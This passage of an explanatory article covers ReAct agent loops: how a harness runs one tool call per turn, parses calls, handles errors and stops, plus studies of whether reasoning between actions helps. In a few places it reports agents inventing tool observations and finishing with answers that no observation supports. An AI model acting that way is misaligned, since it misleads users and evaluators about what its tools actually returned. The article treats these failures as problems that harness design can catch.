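# ReAct-style agent loops with one tool call per turn: how they run, repeat themselves and finish

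## What is a reasoning-and-acting loop?

A reasoning-and-acting loop is a way of running a language model so that it can look things up and carry out tasks as well as write. A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. On its own, it can answer a question only from what it learned in training. Inside the loop, the model writes some reasoning, requests an action such as a web search, reads the result and reasons again, until it gives an answer. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the pattern its name, a contraction of "reason" and "act", and current software for building agents still uses it.

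An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes text, and an ordinary program called the harness sends the model its input, runs the actions specified in the model's text and controls when the loop ends. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. When an agent goes wrong, for example by running the same search nine times, the fault can lie in either.

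A tool is a function that the harness can run on request, such as a search engine or a calculator. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and its arguments. The harness runs the call and returns an observation, which is the tool's result or an error message. It then adds the call and the observation to the context, which is all the input the model has when it writes. Any reasoning the model writes before a call is a thought. One pass through these steps is a turn, and the full sequence of thoughts, calls and observations in a run is its trajectory. The run normally ends when the model calls the final-answer tool, which only ends the run and returns its argument as the answer. Programmers give this tool names like `finish`, `submit` or `final_answer`.

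### The formal picture

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent acting in an environment, which for a tool-using agent means whatever its tools can reach. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ of allowed actions. It picks according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the context:

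$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The context is just everything the agent has seen and done so far, in order.

ReAct makes one change to this. It enlarges the set of actions from $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, meaning any text the model might write. An action taken from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. When the agent takes an ordinary action, the environment responds, and the context grows by the action and the new observation. When the agent takes a thought $\hat{a}_t$, nothing outside the context changes and no observation comes back. The context grows by the thought alone:

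$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought is an action that doesn't affect the outside world, but it can help because the model reads it as part of the context when choosing its next step. Getting from a question and several pages of search results to the right next search can take a lot of inference, and a model that may only write tool calls has to do all of it silently. Writing a thought lets the model do part of that inference in text that the next step can use. Yao and colleagues show an agent without thoughts that makes three tool calls on a question and then cannot produce the correct final answer, because the answer requires reasoning over all the earlier steps.

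In *ReAct*, a summary for Google's research blog, Yao and Cao (2022) wrote that thoughts affect the model's "internal state". This wording is slightly loose, because the model in their main experiments was frozen (not trained further). A thought changed the model's input text but not its parameters.

Adding $\mathcal{L}$ makes the set of possible actions unlimited, so a system could not realistically learn from scratch which ones are useful. Yao and colleagues therefore started with a model that already wrote fluently, Google's PaLM-540B, and put one to six example trajectories in its prompt. People wrote these examples, typing their thoughts above the actions they took.

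How often the model should think depends on the task. For question answering, the examples repeat a strict cycle of thought, action and observation. For tasks with long strings of simple actions, such as finding and cleaning a knife in a simulated kitchen, thoughts appear only occasionally, and the model chooses when to write one. In practice, the kitchen game departs slightly from the formalism, because each thought takes up a move and receives only "OK." in place of an observation.

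### A question from start to finish

For questions about facts, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions on Wikipedia:

- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the page with that name. If no such page exists, it returns the names of similar pages.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like pressing Ctrl+F in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ends the task with that answer.

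These tools are deliberately weak. Better search systems existed in 2022, but the researchers wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and force the model to find information by reasoning about where to look.

Many of the test questions in the ReAct paper came from HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-hop questions, which require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. One example trajectory in the prompt answers a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) The trajectory takes five turns.

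1. The opening thought is a plan: find the Colorado orogeny, find which area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation. The action is `search[Colorado orogeny]`. The observation describes mountain building in Colorado and its surroundings.
2. The next thought notes that this passage does not mention an eastern sector. The action is `lookup[eastern sector]`, and the observation is a sentence placing that sector in the High Plains.
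3. The thought is now that the High Plains are the area in question, so their elevation is what remains to be found. The action is `search[High Plains]`. The observation is a dead end of sorts, since the name covers two distinct regions.
4. The thought settles on the region in the United States, and the action is `search[High Plains (United States)]`. According to the observation, the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet from east to west.
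5. The last thought repeats those figures and concludes that they are the answer. The action is `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]`, and the run is over.

The opening plan could not have included a step for the ambiguous place name, because the ambiguity only became known from the search in the third turn. A model that had to write out all its searches at the start would have stopped there without an answer. The trajectory also makes the answer easy to audit. Turn 2's observation gives the region, and turn 4's gives the elevation. The only step not backed by an observation is the choice of the American High Plains over the other region, which requires only knowing which country Colorado is in.

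### What came before

Most of the parts existed before ReAct. Written reasoning came from chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put worked solutions in the prompt, so that a model given a word problem about tennis balls would write out the arithmetic before the total. They also tested whether the reasoning itself improved the answers. When they had a model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or write the reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. This is decent evidence for the idea behind a thought in ReAct, that text that changes only the context can improve what the model writes next, provided the text is meaningful and comes first.

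A chain of thought has no actions or observations, so if the model misremembers a fact in the first line, only its own memory can correct the error later in the chain. Wei and colleagues give the example of a plan for a robot to fetch an energy bar. The plan is complete, including the final "done()", before the robot has moved.

Acting in a loop has a separate history. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the text of the current page and a few other details, and had to issue one command: run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage, for example. The harness then discarded the context and began the next step with a new summary, which was the model's only record of what it had done. The command "End: Answer" ended the browsing, and the model then wrote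 its answer. So the one-action step and the explicit command to finish both predate ReAct. WebGPT did not include written reasoning between commands. It was also expensive to make, because it required around 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing and about 21,500 human comparisons of answers.

The other two predecessors came from robotics. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot. Its language model scores a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge", by how likely each is to be a useful next step for the instruction, rather than writing free text. A separate component estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each skill from its current state. The system multiplies the two probabilities, runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill's name to the prompt and repeats until the highest-scoring skill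 is "done".

The language model in SayCan therefore sees a list of what the robot tried, but not the results. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Inner Monologue* that this amounts to assuming every step succeeds. Their system added feedback to the prompt as text: whether the last skill worked, which objects were in view, and what a person said when asked. In a simulated block-moving test with deliberate disturbances, they compared a version that received only object lists with one that also received success reports. The reports raised the success rate on five of eight tasks (for example, from 56% to 70% for putting blocks in matching bowls), left one unchanged and lowered two by a few points. Such uneven gains are what one might expect from feedback that covers only the most recent action.

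Yao and colleagues present ReAct as building on Inner Monologue, which they credit with closing the loop between a language model and its environment. They object that its "monologue" consists mostly of reports from outside, with little thinking, although one version did add some chain-of-thought reasoning about which goals the robot had met. ReAct was more general. It put freely written thoughts, actions and observations into a single running text, for tasks as different as fact-checking and online shopping, and it needed only a handful of examples in a prompt. On all four benchmarks in the ReAct paper, it outscored the same model acting without thoughts.

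### Three constraints on the loop

A designer can make such a loop stricter than the original by requiring the agent to follow three rules. It must make exactly one tool call per turn. It must not repeat a call that cannot return anything new. It must answer only through the final-answer tool, and only when its observations support the answer. The 2022 paper uses one call per turn as its format but has no explicit rule for the other two.

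The format came from the hand-written question-answering trajectories used as examples, which have one action after each thought. The model continued in the same style. Yao and colleagues did not test this format against an agent that requests several searches at once. In Hugging Face's *Agents*, the reference documentation for the smolagents library, a step is still one thought followed by one tool call and its execution, although the library also has a setting for running tool calls in parallel.

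The context in ReAct holds every earlier call and its result, so the model has the information to notice that it is about to repeat itself, but it can still pick the same action again. Yao and colleagues describe a frequent error pattern in which the model repeatedly generates its previous thoughts and actions. Their only safeguard was a step limit, which ends a repeating run but does not prevent the repetition. The limit was seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark.

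Banning all repeated calls would not work, even with three tools this simple. `lookup` returns the next matching sentence, so calling it twice with the same string can return two different sentences. This is a productive repeat, and banning it would stop `lookup` from getting past the first match. A second `search[High Plains]` straight after the first would return the same text, which makes it an exact repeat.

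`finish` accepts whatever answer the model puts between the brackets, even one that its observations don't support. In one of the paper's own trajectories, the question was whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first. The model searched for San Marco and got a description of the district in Venice, then searched for About Time and found no page. It then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film, concluded that San Marco came first, and finished with that answer. No observation in the run mentioned either game. The answer matched the benchmark's answer key, so it scored as correct, and only a manual reading revealed the problem. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct ReAct runs this way and found invented reasoning or facts in three of them (6%).

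WebGPT was stricter on this point a year earlier, because its model could not start writing an answer until it had saved at least one quotation from a page. This requirement was weak, since the quotation did not have to be relevant to the answer.

An agent's final answer can be supported by the observations in its run and still be false. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying that the flight is booked, when the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database. If the booking tool returned a false confirmation, the agent's statement would pass a harness's comparison with the observations, but the customer would have no seat. Smolagents lets developers add such a comparison by writing optional functions that inspect the proposed answer and the agent's memory before the harness accepts the answer.

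## What happens in one turn?

The model's part in a turn is to write one stretch of text. The harness does the rest, and a developer can read in its code exactly what it does. In the third turn of the Colorado question, when the agent searches for "High Plains", the harness goes through eight steps:

1. It assembles the context from the instructions, a description of each tool, the question, and the thoughts, calls and observations of the first two turns.
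2. It sends the context to the model, usually through an API (an interface that lets one program make requests to another), and the model starts generating text.
3. Generation stops, either because the model has completed its call or because it has produced a marker that the harness told the API to stop at.
4. The harness parses the output, picking out the tool's name, `search`, and the argument, "High Plains".
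5. It validates the call by checking that a tool named `search` exists and accepts this argument.
6. It executes the call, which here means fetching a page from Wikipedia.
7. It appends the observation to the context.
8. It counts the turn and compares the total with the step limit.

As pseudocode, the whole loop takes 20 lines:

```
context = [instructions, tool_descriptions, task]
for turn in 1 .. step_limit:
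    output = model(context, stop = "Observation:")
    context.append(output)
    call, problem = parse(output)
    if problem:                          # no call, or one the parser can't read
        observation = "Error: " + problem
    elif call.tool not in tools:
        observation = "Error: unknown tool. Available: " + names(tools)
    elif not fits_schema(call.arguments, tools[call.tool]):
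        observation = "Error: wrong arguments for " + call.tool
    elif call.tool == "final_answer":
        return call.arguments["answer"]
    else:
        try:
            observation = tools[call.tool].run(call.arguments)
        except ToolError as e:
            observation = "Error: " + e.message
    context.append("Observation: " + observation)
return "No answer: step limit reached"
```

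When a call is unreadable, names an unknown tool or has a wrong argument, or when a tool crashes, the loop records the failure as text in the context, where the model can read it on its next turn. Only a final answer or the step limit ends the run.

The model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so every turn starts with the full context again. In OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the request after a tool call contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output. An API may store this history for the developer, but the model still has to process it. Tool descriptions also take up space in the context, and OpenAI bills them as input. It suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

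### The same call in two formats

In the older format, the model writes its call as plain text. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published the code that runs the original loop on GPT-3. The prompt describes the three Wikipedia actions and gives worked examples. On turn 3, the harness types "Thought 3:" at the end of the context and the model continues from there, which produces something like this:

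```
Thought 3: The eastern sector reaches the High Plains, so I need their elevation.
Action 3: Search[High Plains]
```

The parser is a single line of Python that splits the output at the "Action 3:" label, keeping the text before it as the thought and the text after it as the action. If the split fails, perhaps because the model left out the label, the harness keeps the first line as the thought and discards the rest. It then adds "Action 3:" and has the model write one more line. That turn takes two model calls, so a limit of seven turns allows up to fourteen calls.

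In the newer format, the developer describes each tool in a schema, a formal list of its arguments and their types, and sends the schemas with the request. Here is a schema for `search` in the form that OpenAI's API accepts. It is in JSON, a common notation for structured data:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "search",
  "description": "Returns the start of the Wikipedia page with this name.",
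  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"entity": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["entity"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The API then returns the call as an object of its own, separate from any prose the model wrote:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_03",
  "name": "search",
  "arguments": "{\"entity\": \"High Plains\"}"
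}
```

The harness now reads the `name` field instead of looking for a label in running text. It then decodes the arguments, runs the search and sends back the result with the same `call_id`, which links the result to the call.

A model that calls functions through an API is still writing text. According to OpenAI, the API inserts the function definitions into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the context, in a syntax the model was trained on. The provider now parses the calls and trains the model on the notation, which is an improvement over putting a few examples in a prompt.

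With `strict` set to true, the API reliably makes calls follow the schema. Otherwise, it only tries to. Strict mode requires the schema to list every field as required and forbid extra ones, so an optional argument has to allow the value `null`. If a fine-tuned model (one that a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn, OpenAI switches strict mode off for those calls, which matters for a loop with a one-call limit. A careful harness therefore still validates the arguments itself. Neither strict mode nor the harness's validation checks whether the arguments are sensible, so a search for "High Planes" instead of "High Plains" would pass both.

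With the structured format, the model can also skip the thought. In the text format, a thought comes before the action because the harness has already added the label for it. A structured response has separate places for prose and tool calls, and the model can leave the prose empty. A tutorial on Fareed Khan's website reports a run in which Llama 3.3 70B produced tool calls but no thoughts, although the prompt explicitly asked for them. The tutorial fixes this by splitting the turn into two model calls and offering no tools in the first, so that the model can only write prose.

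KodeAgent, a Python library for building agents, requires its ReAct agent to answer with a JSON object that has a `thought` field, an `action` field for the tool's name and an `args` field. The punctuation is awkward because `args` is itself JSON packed into a string, with a backslash before each quotation mark. Much of the prompt consists of warnings about empty arguments, wrong parameter names and the wrong kind of quotation mark.

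### Stopping before the observation

In the text format, the model can invent observations. An observation follows every action in the examples, and a language model continues text in whatever way the context makes likely. After `Action 3: Search[High Plains]`, the most likely next line is an observation, and the model can write a fluent one even though no search has run. It might make up an elevation range for the High Plains, such as 2,000 to 5,000 feet, add a thought that this settles the question, and finish with reasoning that looks fine.

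A stop sequence, which is a string the harness sends with its request, prevents this. When the model generates that string, the API ends generation and returns only the text before it. In the third turn, Yao's code uses a line break followed by "Observation 3:" as the stop sequence. The harness then runs the search and writes the observation line itself.

The API looks for an exact match, so the safeguard misses an invented result that the model labels "Result:" instead of "Observation:". It also cuts off a model that has a legitimate reason to write "Observation:", for example as a heading in a lab report.

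Some current models do not accept stop sequences. In the forum thread *Does Responses API support `stop` parameter or not?*, a developer tried to send one through OpenAI's Responses API and got an error message suggesting that `stop` might be a misspelling of `store`. *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reports that GPT-5.4 also rejects the parameter in OpenAI's older Chat Completions API. A text-format loop on such a model has to find the marker itself, either by watching the output as it arrives or by cutting it afterwards. Cutting it afterwards gives the same result but adds the cost of generating text that the harness throws away.

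The harness must not put the uncut output into the context, because an invented observation looks exactly like a real one there. For the same reason, any check of the final answer against the observations should use the harness's record of what the tools returned, not every line that starts with "Observation".

Structured calls make this failure much less likely because the message format has a separate place for the tool's result, which the harness fills. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, a guide to calling tools with Claude models, describes a response that ends once the model has made its calls, with `tool_use` as the stop reason.

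### Errors as observations in smolagents

The smolagents library from Hugging Face (2024) combines these parts in two kinds of agent. The tool-calling agent makes its calls in JSON. The code agent, which is the default, writes a snippet of Python that calls the tools as functions. Both run in the same outer loop, with a default limit of 20 turns, according to the library's code as of late 2025 and the documentation for version 1.26.0, released in 2026.

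In the 2025 code, both agents send two stop sequences, "Observation:" and "Calling tools:". The second presumably keeps the model from writing out a tool call as prose. The code agent also sends the tag that closes a code block, so that generation ends when the snippet does. The API omits the stop sequence from its response, so the harness restores the closing tag before storing the output. According to a comment in the code, seeing the tag in earlier turns encourages the model to close later snippets properly. In version 1.26.0, the Hugging Face class for running models locally still accepts stop sequences.

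The tool-calling agent also keeps a text parser in reserve. If the response contains no structured call, the harness tries to read one from the prose before it gives up. After that, a faulty call produces one of these messages:

| What went wrong | What the model reads on its next turn |
|---|---|
| The output contains no readable call | A parsing error with its cause |
| The tool does not exist | "Unknown tool serch, should be one of: search, lookup, final_answer." |
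| The arguments do not fit the tool | The validator's complaint |
| The tool crashed | The tool's name, the arguments, the error, and advice to try again or use another tool |

A faulty call raises an error inside the turn. The outer loop catches the error and stores it in the record of that turn, and the run continues. When the harness assembles the next context, it turns past errors into messages alongside past observations. According to the Hugging Face documentation, version 1.26.0 still does this. The faulty turn counts towards the limit, so an agent that misspells a tool's name three times has used three of its 20 turns.

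One kind of error, a failed request to the model, ends the run at once. The harness raises it to the developer because, according to a code comment, the fault lies in the implementation. The comment attributes all other errors to the model, which isn't always right. If a search tool fails because a website is down, the model did nothing wrong, but it is still told to "try again". This is good advice if the outage is brief, but if it is permanent, the agent may repeat the call until the turns run out.

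An error message is more useful when it includes what the model needs to correct the call, as the message about the unknown tool does by listing the valid names. KodeAgent's prompt includes a made-up example in which the model calls `web_search` with no arguments, gets an error about the missing `query` argument, and repeats the call with a query.

A harness can also repair a bad call without involving the model. KodeAgent has a second agent, built on structured calls, that reports unknown tools back to the model but accepts misnamed arguments to its final-answer tool. The answer should arrive under the key `result`, but the harness also accepts `answer`, `response`, `output` and a few others. According to a comment in the code, this is for small models, which tend to make up argument names. Accepting these names is sensible because the meaning is clear and an error would use up a turn. It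 would be a bad idea to do the same for a tool that deletes files.

Yao's recovery step is also a repair of this kind. The malformed output never enters the context, so the context contains only well-formed turns for the model to imitate. Smolagents instead gives the model an error message describing what it did wrong. Repair suits formatting mistakes, where a clean record helps and the model gains little from seeing the error. An error message suits mistakes about the task or the tools, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, because the harness cannot infer the intended action.

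### Holding the model to one call

Neither format by itself limits a turn to one call. A structured response can contain a list of calls. In Yao's Wikipedia loop, the model could write two action lines before it reached the stop sequence, and the parser would then pass the second line to the tool as part of the first action's text. Yao's code for the kitchen game prevents this by using a line break as the stop sequence, so the harness takes over after a single line.

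That trick works only when an action fits on one line. A developer who wants the limit can impose it in three other ways.

The simplest way to get one tool call per turn is to ask for it in the prompt. KodeAgent's prompt says "One action per response" and bans multiple tool calls. It also includes an example in which the agent uses two separate turns to add 10 and 15 and to find festivals in Tokyo. Such instructions make multiple calls less likely but don't rule them out. With recent models, they may also have to override default behavior. According to Anthropic, Claude models from the fourth generation on make parallel calls by default whenever a request would benefit from several tools. KodeAgent's format helps enforce the rule because each object has room for only one action, but nothing prevents a model from writing two objects.

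The number of tool calls a model makes in a turn can depend on the layout of the message history as well as on its instructions. Anthropic warns developers who want parallel calls that returning the results in separate messages "teaches" Claude to stop calling tools in parallel.

The API setting is firmer. In OpenAI's API, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits a response to zero or one call. The documentation for LangChain, another agent library, gives an example in which GPT-4.1 mini made one call with the setting off, although the prompt explicitly asked for two. The equivalent setting in Anthropic's API is `disable_parallel_tool_use`.

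By default, both APIs let the model reply in prose without calling a tool, which is awkward for a loop that accepts answers only through a final-answer tool. OpenAI's `tool_choice: "required"` setting demands at least one call, so combining it with the one-call limit should give exactly one. Anthropic offers an equivalent combination for some models, but not for its newest ones, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. With these models, a developer can use the API to limit a turn to one call but not to require one, so the harness needs a rule for turns that contain no call.

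The Anthropic setting is also easy to misplace. It belongs inside the `tool_choice` object, not at the top level of the request, and it has to be on the request that produces the calls. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* explains that adding it to a later request doesn't affect calls the model has already made.

The third option is for the harness to enforce the limit after the model answers. This works with any model and any format, and it is the only one of the three options that the developer fully controls. agent-core's *Source code for agent.execution.tool_loop* shows a simple version in which the harness shortens the list of calls to a set maximum and runs only the calls still on it. With the maximum set to one, only the first call runs.

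If the harness silently cuts the list but leaves all three calls in the context with only one result, the model may write its next thought as though all three searches had run. Anthropic's API requires a result for every call. According to the guide, developers should return an error for any call the harness chose not to run, with a short explanation, such as that an earlier call failed. A harness with a one-call limit can return an error explaining that it runs one call per turn. The model can then request the second search again if it still needs it.

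The harness could instead reject the whole batch and tell the model to choose one call. This avoids assuming that the first call is the one to run, but it uses a turn without returning any tool results. For searches and other read-only calls, running the first seems better. Rejecting the batch makes more sense when the calls change something and their order matters, for example when one writes a file and the next deletes the old copy.

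The tool-calling agent in smolagents accepts several tool calls in one response, although the Hugging Face documentation describes one call per step. To get the one-call loop, a developer would have to turn off parallel calls at the model's API or replace the method that processes them.

In the 2025 code, a turn with several tool calls can lose the observations from calls that succeeded. The harness runs the calls at the same time and writes their observations into memory only after all of them have succeeded. If one of three calls fails, the turn's record gets the error but not the other two observations, even though those calls may have run to completion. With three searches, this only wastes some work. But if one of the completed calls sent an email, the model's next context has no observation confirming that it was sent.

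All three methods count calls, but one call can perform many actions. The default agent in smolagents formally makes one call per turn, because the harness treats each Python snippet as a single call to `python_interpreter`. A snippet can run ten searches in a loop, and the model sees none of the results until the snippet finishes. A limit on calls therefore ensures that the model sees the results of every action before the next one only if each call performs a single action.

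## Does reasoning between actions improve results?

In the 2022 experiments, writing thoughts between actions improved results slightly on factual questions and greatly on tasks in a simulated household. In later studies, the benefit depended heavily on the task and the model, and the thoughts sometimes made results worse.

### The 2022 experiments

Yao and colleagues made the prompts that competed with ReAct by deleting parts of its example trajectories. Deleting the thoughts gave an acting-only prompt. Deleting the actions and observations gave a chain-of-thought prompt, with which the model reasons from memory. The comparison between ReAct and acting only is therefore fairly clean, because both prompts contain the same solved tasks. These are the results for PaLM-540B on the two question benchmarks:

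| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts raised scores by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. HotpotQA was scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches the answer key. ReAct still scored below chain of thought on HotpotQA, and below the plain prompt, which had neither reasoning nor tools. PaLM did better there from memory than with the weak Wikipedia tools. Yao and colleagues attribute ReAct's better result on FEVER to the need to look up the small details that may separate a true claim from a false one.

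The gains were much larger on tasks with long strings of actions. The researchers tested 134 games in ALFWorld, the household text game, with six versions of each prompt. The best ReAct version succeeded in 71% of games and the worst in 48%, while the best acting-only version succeeded in 45%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that meets a written request, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for the acting-only method. Human experts had a success rate of 59.6%.

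The content of the thoughts also seemed to matter. In another ALFWorld test, the example thoughts imitated Inner Monologue and were limited to breaking down the current goal and naming the current subgoal. They omitted reasoning about when a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best score with these thoughts was 53%.

Yao and colleagues also combined ReAct with self-consistency, a method that samples many chains of thought (here 21) and takes the most common answer. Self-consistency alone scored 33.4 on HotpotQA and 60.4 on FEVER. The best method on HotpotQA ran ReAct first and switched to self-consistency if ReAct ran out of steps, which scored 35.1. The best method on FEVER ran self-consistency first and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the sampled chains agreed, which scored 64.6. Such gains would be expected if memory and lookup fail on different questions.

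In the last experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, on 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers. With prompting alone, ReAct had been the worst of the four methods on these models, which struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples. After fine-tuning, it was the best. The fine-tuned 8B model beat the 62B model prompted with any of the four methods, and the fine-tuned 62B model likewise beat the prompted 540B model. Fine-tuning on chains of thought worked much less well, perhaps because it teaches a model to memorize facts instead of looking them up.

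### Why the runs failed

Yao and colleagues labelled 200 ReAct and chain-of-thought trajectories by hand to understand the HotpotQA result. For each method, they used 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones.

| Group | Label | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Correct answers | Invented reasoning or facts (false positives) | 6% | 14% |
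| Incorrect answers | Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Incorrect answers | Useless search result | 23% | – |
| Incorrect answers | Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Incorrect answers | Right answer, worded differently from the key | 29% | 28% |

The percentages are shares of each group, not of all questions. ReAct missed about 73% of the questions, so reasoning errors caused it to miss roughly a third of all questions, compared with about a ninth for chain of thought. Invented facts caused chain of thought to miss around 40% of all questions. ReAct almost eliminated that problem by looking things up, but poor reasoning and bad searches offset the gain.

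The "reasoning error" label includes runs that got stuck repeating earlier steps. The table doesn't count these separately, so it doesn't show how much of the 47% is looping rather than bad inference. The difference in false positives, three runs against seven, could easily be due to chance, unlike the difference between 0% and 56%.

### The brittleness critique

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that the thoughts were not what made ReAct succeed on ALFWorld. They ran the game on newer models and changed the worked examples in the prompt in three ways:

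- **Place.** They merged all the thoughts in an example into a single one at the start, before any action.
- **Content.** They replaced useful thoughts with a placebo along the lines of "take a deep breath", reversed the order of sentences, or added failed actions with and without explanations.
- **Similarity.** They swapped object names for synonyms, changed the goal location, showed only the shortest solutions, or took the examples from a different type of task.

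*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added an acting-only condition, which the 2024 version lacked, and tests on WebShop. The table gives its ALFWorld success rates in percent.

| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
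| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The case against interleaving is that moving the thoughts to the start, rather than placing them between actions, raised the scores of all three OpenAI models by 11 to 19 points. Two of the models also did slightly better when a placebo replaced the thoughts, which suggests that the content of the thoughts wasn't what helped. Taking both examples from another task ruined the results, even though the tasks share most of their actions. With examples of putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5-Instruct succeeded in only 9% of games that required putting two objects there, down from 52% with matching examples. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the examples rather than reasoning.

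The finding about examples is strong, since every model's performance collapsed, but it is not specific to ReAct. When the researchers put the thoughts at the start and took both examples from another task, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. These models seem to have had a general weakness in how they used worked examples.

The evidence that the content of the thoughts doesn't matter is weaker. Claude's score nearly halved with placebo thoughts, as Yao and colleagues would have predicted. A prompt that puts the thoughts at the start still has the model write a plan, so its success is evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions, but not against reasoning.

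In the acting-only comparison, GPT-4-0613 did far better without thoughts, and the difference is much too large to be chance in 60 games. The other three differences are between 6 and 14 points, go in both directions, and could be noise with 60 or 134 games per model. Every model scored 8% or below on WebShop under every prompt, so those scores can't show whether thoughts help. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld in all conditions because it added explanations that kept the parser from reading its actions.

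The critique by Bhambri and colleagues applies to ReAct's claims about planning in household and shopping tasks. It does not extend to the results on HotpotQA and FEVER, which they did not test. In a household task, a plan to check the cabinets one by one remains useful whatever the first cabinet contains. They note that the guidance can be moved to the start only because ALFWorld does not change dynamically. The Colorado question allowed no such fixed plan because its place name was ambiguous. The critique also does not affect the finding that lookup reduces invented facts, or the fine-tuning result.

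### Reasoning on and off in current models

Developers now train models to reason before they answer and to call tools from a schema, without worked examples in the prompt. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 that add, remove or limit these models' reasoning report mixed results.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports a clear gain from reasoning in a group of cooperating agents, tested on a benchmark of grid puzzles. Removing one agent's scratchpad for thoughts lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.50% to 51.75%, and cut the cost by 32%. The system without the scratchpad still scored far above the 30.00% from a single chain-of-thought call. Dividing up the work and checking answers by running code helped more than the scratchpad did.

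Other studies found no overall gain. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) tested a "think" tool that only records a thought in the context. Forcing an agent to call it before every step did not consistently improve results on retail, airline and phone tasks. In *ToolSearcher* (2026), switching on the built-in thinking mode of three models improved some scores but not their overall choice of tools.

Reasoning can also replace one kind of mistake with another. According to *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), thinking nearly eliminated needless tool calls, but the model missed more of the calls it should have made. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes individual runs with missed calls. In one, the agent worked through a computation in its thoughts and gave a confident wrong answer, when running code would have solved it. In another,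 it decided that an online document was inaccessible without searching for it. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

Whether reasoning helps also depends on the type of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested the effect of having Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus think before each action in simulated physical environments. Perception and planning improved overall, but success fell on tasks that need precise movement, such as alignment and navigation.

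A study that only compares agents with different habits is harder to interpret. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents that reasoned at length before acting made fewer tool calls, over 70% of which succeeded, while agents that reasoned briefly made more calls and succeeded less often. But better-trained agents might be better at both reasoning and calling tools without one causing the other.

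If a model keeps reasoning in its visible output after thinking is switched off, a comparison between thinking on and off will underestimate what reasoning contributes. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies this problem by examining whether the thinking switch in three Qwen3 models suppresses reasoning before the answer.

### Which thoughts can an agent skip?

A thought may remain useful for several turns, so the model need not write a new one each time. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how long thoughts remain useful by taking successful trajectories, deleting every thought after a chosen turn and having the model generate the later actions again. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others were enough for the model to recover actions several turns later.

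Generating all those actions is expensive, so the researchers used a cheaper test. For an action $a$ made of $M$ tokens (short pieces of text), they computed the average log-probability that the model gives it in a context $h$:

$$\ell(a \mid h) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \pi(a_m \mid h, a_{<m})$$

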